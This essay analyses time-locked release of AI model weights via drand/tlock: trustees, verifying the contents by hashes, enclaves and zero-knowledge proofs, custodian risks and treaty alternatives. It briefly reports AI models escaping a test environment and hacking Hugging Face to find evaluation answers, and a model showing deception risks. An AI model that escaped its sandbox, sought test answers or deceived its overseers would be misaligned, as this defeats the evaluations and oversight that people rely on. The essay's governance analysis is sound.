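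The order of the layers matters too. If the recipients' layer is on the inside, a government can't check before the date that the company used the right public key. If it is on the outside, the government can remove it immediately to check the key, then store the timelocked file under new keys of its own. But any recipient could then publish the timelocked file, which anyone could open on the date.

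### A promise nobody can cancel

Once other people have copies of a locked file, the company can't cancel or extend the lock. This is the main attraction for the people the company promised access to. A new owner can't go back on the promise, and a government can't make the company withdraw the file.

It is also the main danger, because developers often learn what a model can do after releasing it. In July 2026, weeks after Europe first got access, cyber tests revealed alarming behaviour in Claude Mythos 5. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. If Anthropic had timelocked the weights in June, it would have set the release date without knowing this.

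Postponing a release is a normal safety measure. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, in July 2025 to do more safety tests, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* If timelocked copies had already been in circulation, the delay would not have stopped them from opening. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release, so a company can't rely on the safeguards it built into a model before locking it.

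The law could also change while a file is locked. In July 2026 the newsletter Interconnects expected the US government to ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models meaningfully above roughly the level of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. A timelocked file would open regardless, so a release that was legal when the company locked the file might be illegal by the time it opened.

The company could give the inner key to trustees, who could stop the release by refusing to use it. But they could also block a release that is merely inconvenient, not just a dangerous one. The company can only choose how many of them have to agree.

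The timelock makes it possible to set a high number of trustees needed to block a release. Suppose seven trustees hold shares of the inner key and any two can release it. The release would be blocked only if six of them refused or lost their shares. Letting two people open such a file would normally be reckless, but here two corrupt trustees couldn't open it early without a threshold of drand's operators as well. The trustees could still stop the release if nearly all of them thought the model was too dangerous, but they couldn't recover the file if quicknet shut down before the release date.

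### Is the right model inside?

Before the unlock date, recipients can't tell whether the file contains the promised weights, an older model or nothing useful, and tlock's own check doesn't help them find out.

The easiest safeguard is for the company to publish a hash of the weights now. When the file opens, anyone can hash its contents and compare the result with the published hash. A mismatch would prove that the company had broken its promise, but by 2046 the company might no longer exist to be sued. The hash also doesn't show that the company ever used those weights. *Proof of retention* points out that a developer could register a file of zeros and keep it, so an outside auditor has to confirm that the hash comes from a real model.

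*Proof of retention* proposes that developers regularly publish short mathematical proofs that they still have a retired model's file. Storing a model for thirty years would cost about $10,000, including spare copies. These proofs could support a timelock by showing that the developer could still lock the weights again if the network closed.

#### Witnessed encryption

An auditor could watch the company lock the file. The work could happen in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into and that can certify which program it ran. The program would:

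1. Load the weights and compute their hash.
2. Run the model on test questions and compare the answers with those from the company's public service.
3. Encrypt the weights with a fresh file key, and timelock the key.
4. Output the locked file, the hash and a certificate, then erase its copy of the key.

The testing step has a precedent. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how Anthropic and UK AISI tested a model in an enclave set up by OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. The setup hid the weights from the institute and the institute's biology questions from Anthropic. Each side could approve or refuse every computation. The evaluation took less than two hours, according to the paper, and did not involve encrypting a file for later release.

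*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that enclaves shift trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and that attackers may extract secrets through side channels such as timing. For a timelock, the enclave has to stay secure for only a few hours, but if it leaked the file key during that time, the lock would be worthless from the first day.

Without an enclave, the recipients could check a random sample. The company would encrypt the weights in 1,000 pieces, each with its own key. The recipients would pick 50 pieces, and the company would give those keys to an auditor, who would compare the contents with the model in use. If a tenth of the pieces were wrong, the auditor would notice 99.5% of the time. If only one was wrong, the auditor would probably miss it, and one bad piece might be enough to ruin the model.

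#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The recipients would need proof both that a particular set of hidden weights produces the answers customers get and that the locked file contains those weights.

Researchers have made progress on the first statement, although the proofs take a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Song reports that the most efficient full system takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to process the prompt. Song's own method checks only a random sample of the computation, but it still needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song's largest test covered part of a model with 30 billion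 parameters.

Before proving anything, the company must commit to its weights, which means publishing a short value that it can't later match to different weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), committing took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, on models of up to 13 billion. If the rate held, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take 34 to 39 hours, which is acceptable for something a company does once.

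*Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a much faster check, which records a run in 5.8 milliseconds and verifies it in about 12. But each proof reveals some of the weights, so a company might hesitate to produce many proofs.

These systems don't prove the second statement. A direct proof would have to cover every step of the cipher that encrypts the file. ChaCha20, which tlock uses, works in 64-byte blocks, so a terabyte of weights takes about 16 billion blocks. For now, a witnessed encryption looks far more practical.

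Even a perfect proof would show only that the answers came from the committed weights, which may not belong to the model the company promised. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a dishonest company can hide a small model inside a much larger one by filling the rest with "ghost weights", which do almost no work, and still produce proofs that pass. Governments promised a trillion-parameter model would then open a small one. The company could reassure them by proving that the committed weights gave answers that customers had already received from its public service. This would show that the locked model was the one people had used, whatever its size.

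The recipients also need more than the weights. Song's list of what determines a model's answers includes the number formats, the hidden instructions, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. A company that wants its model to run in 2046 should lock these in the same file as the weights.

### Volunteers as custodians

League members joined to publish random numbers. A company that locks valuable weights on quicknet makes those members guardians of something governments might badly want, and can do so without asking them.

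The arrangement would also be hard to hide, because a promise of access is credible only if people know about it. With the file's header and the League's directory, an intelligence service would know from the first day whom to approach, and would have twenty years to do so.

drand's operators aren't equipped to guard key shares that protect AI model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it could take one to five years just to secure data centres well enough to keep weights from leaving them, whereas drand nodes can run on small rented servers. The attackers may also include AI systems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their evaluation, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount. An operator guarding a share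 until 2046 would have to withstand much better hackers than those.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar problem between states. The United States would place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked other countries, but a state with powerful AI might take them back by force. The paper's partial solution is for the custodian to destroy the assets as soon as an attack begins. Drand's operators could destroy their shares too, but then nobody could open any other file still locked to quicknet, including letters and bitcoin keys unrelated to AI.

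Those files would also be at risk if a thief went after the master secret to get at one model. An operator that objected to guarding the weights couldn't refuse that one file and could only leave the League. A company that intends to lock weights on quicknet should therefore ask the League first. Because drand is open source, the company could instead help set up a separate network whose operators had agreed to the job and received money for security.

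### What is an old model worth?

Opening the lock early does the most harm in a model's first months, while nothing as capable is freely available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites UK AISI cyber test results, published in July 2026, in which the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025. If the gap stays that small, a thief who steals a year-old model gains little that they couldn't download for free. A twenty-year lock would last at least 34 times as long as the gap.

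The gap isn't a complete measure of danger. A model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't lose that ability with age. It becomes less harmful only if defences improve or the same help is already available elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also notes that the gap between release dates differs from the time attackers need to switch models and the time defenders need to fix what the models find. *Thoughts on open source AI* imagines people colonising Mars in 2100 with the help of a superintelligence that shares their goals, and asks whether releasing an old GPT model would still matter. It probably wouldn't in that world, but the example assumes that defences improved first.

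The same trend makes a long promise less valuable to governments. Leicht argues that countries need AI about as good as their rivals', because small differences may decide who wins in business and who can fend off a cyberattack. A model from 2026 is unlikely to meet that standard in 2030, let alone 2046. Leicht also points out that countries can't stockpile AI capability, because AI takes computing power to run. Europe has about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, so European governments might not be able to use a large model widely even if they could decrypt it.

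Outside researchers could still use old weights to repeat the company's published safety tests and check whether it reported the results honestly. Historians might want the weights as a record of their time, as they do old letters. For both groups, a failed release would be worse than an early one, which would matter much less by 2046.

The calculation would change if the gap between open and closed models grew again, for example because governments restricted open-weight releases. Interconnects expects that any capability limit would rise much more slowly for open models than for closed ones. An old closed model would then remain useful and dangerous for longer.

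The table compares three lock lengths, assuming that quicknet has a 3% chance of shutting down each year, that the League reshares every quarter and that the gap between open and closed models stays the same.

| Lock | Chance that quicknet closes first | Retired sets of shares by then | The model when it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5% | 2 | About level with the best free models |
| 2 years | 6% | 8 | Well behind them |
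| 20 years | 46% | 80 | Mainly of interest to researchers |

A six-month lock is therefore technically the safest, but it covers the period when the model is most dangerous. It makes sense only for a model the company has already tested and would be willing to publish today. The delay might give software makers time to fix the security holes the model can find. A twenty-year lock is much more likely to fail, and the weights will probably matter less to almost everyone by the time it opens.

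### Other custodians

Two alternatives to tlock are an international treaty body that keeps the keys and a group of states that hold the key shares themselves, as in Forethought's plan.

| Custodian | Who could open the file early | What would stop its release | Accountability | Power to stop a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tlock on quicknet | A threshold of operators | Closure or too many lost shares | No known contract, and misuse may leave no trace | None |
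| Treaty body with the keys | Its own staff, or a state that infiltrates it | A vote, a lost budget or members leaving | Audits, inspections and a public record | The body itself |
| Nine states with shares | Any six | Any four that refuse or lose their parts | Each state answers to the others | Any four |

A treaty body can use judgement. It could apply the rule from *Safety cases we can check together* and wait until public models were at least as risky, or postpone a release after a bad test result. Its staff would have chosen the work and could have legal protection and proper security. But its members can put pressure on it. A powerful one could threaten to withdraw its funding the week before a release, and the recipients would be relying on goodwill again.

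The treaty could also do without the lock. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led alliance that could send a model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would run the model for local users. Members would get the model while it was still worth having, but each licensed copy would be one more that could be stolen.

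If states hold the shares, the choice of members matters as much as the threshold. The founding members in Forethought's proposal include the five English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which would be one short of the six needed to decrypt the weights. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included for their role in making chips, and would be just enough to block a decryption. Unlike drand's operators, all nine states would know they were guarding the weights, and they would also have the strongest reasons to decrypt them.

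Under either arrangement, anyone who decrypts the weights can copy them. Some researchers are trying to let groups use a model together without this risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed several approaches, including splitting the parameters among the parties, computing on encrypted data and using secure hardware. It described the hardware approach as still hypothetical. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant has part of the model, and the group regularly changes the parts so that pieces from different times don't fit together, like drand's old and new shares. No participant ever has the full weights. The parties can therefore stop using a model that turns out to be dangerous, which is impossible after a timelock has opened. But the group has to keep cooperating for as long as anybody wants to use the model.

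Hardware could also enforce the promise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips that follow rules agreed between states, which no single state could change. A country that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement gradually, but the others would have warning. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that the technology might need several more years of work. It also suggests that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country beyond its control, which could seize them if the United States broke its word. Similarly, a government that hosted the chips running a foreign model could have access from the start, and some leverage if the supplier tried to cut it off.

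In Forethought's plan, the weights stay locked until six of nine governments decide to open them, so delay and indecision help those that want to refuse. The nine could instead run their own drand network and sign a new round every day. The weights would then open on schedule unless four governments stopped signing. Everyone would notice if they did, and every other file timelocked to the network would be delayed too.
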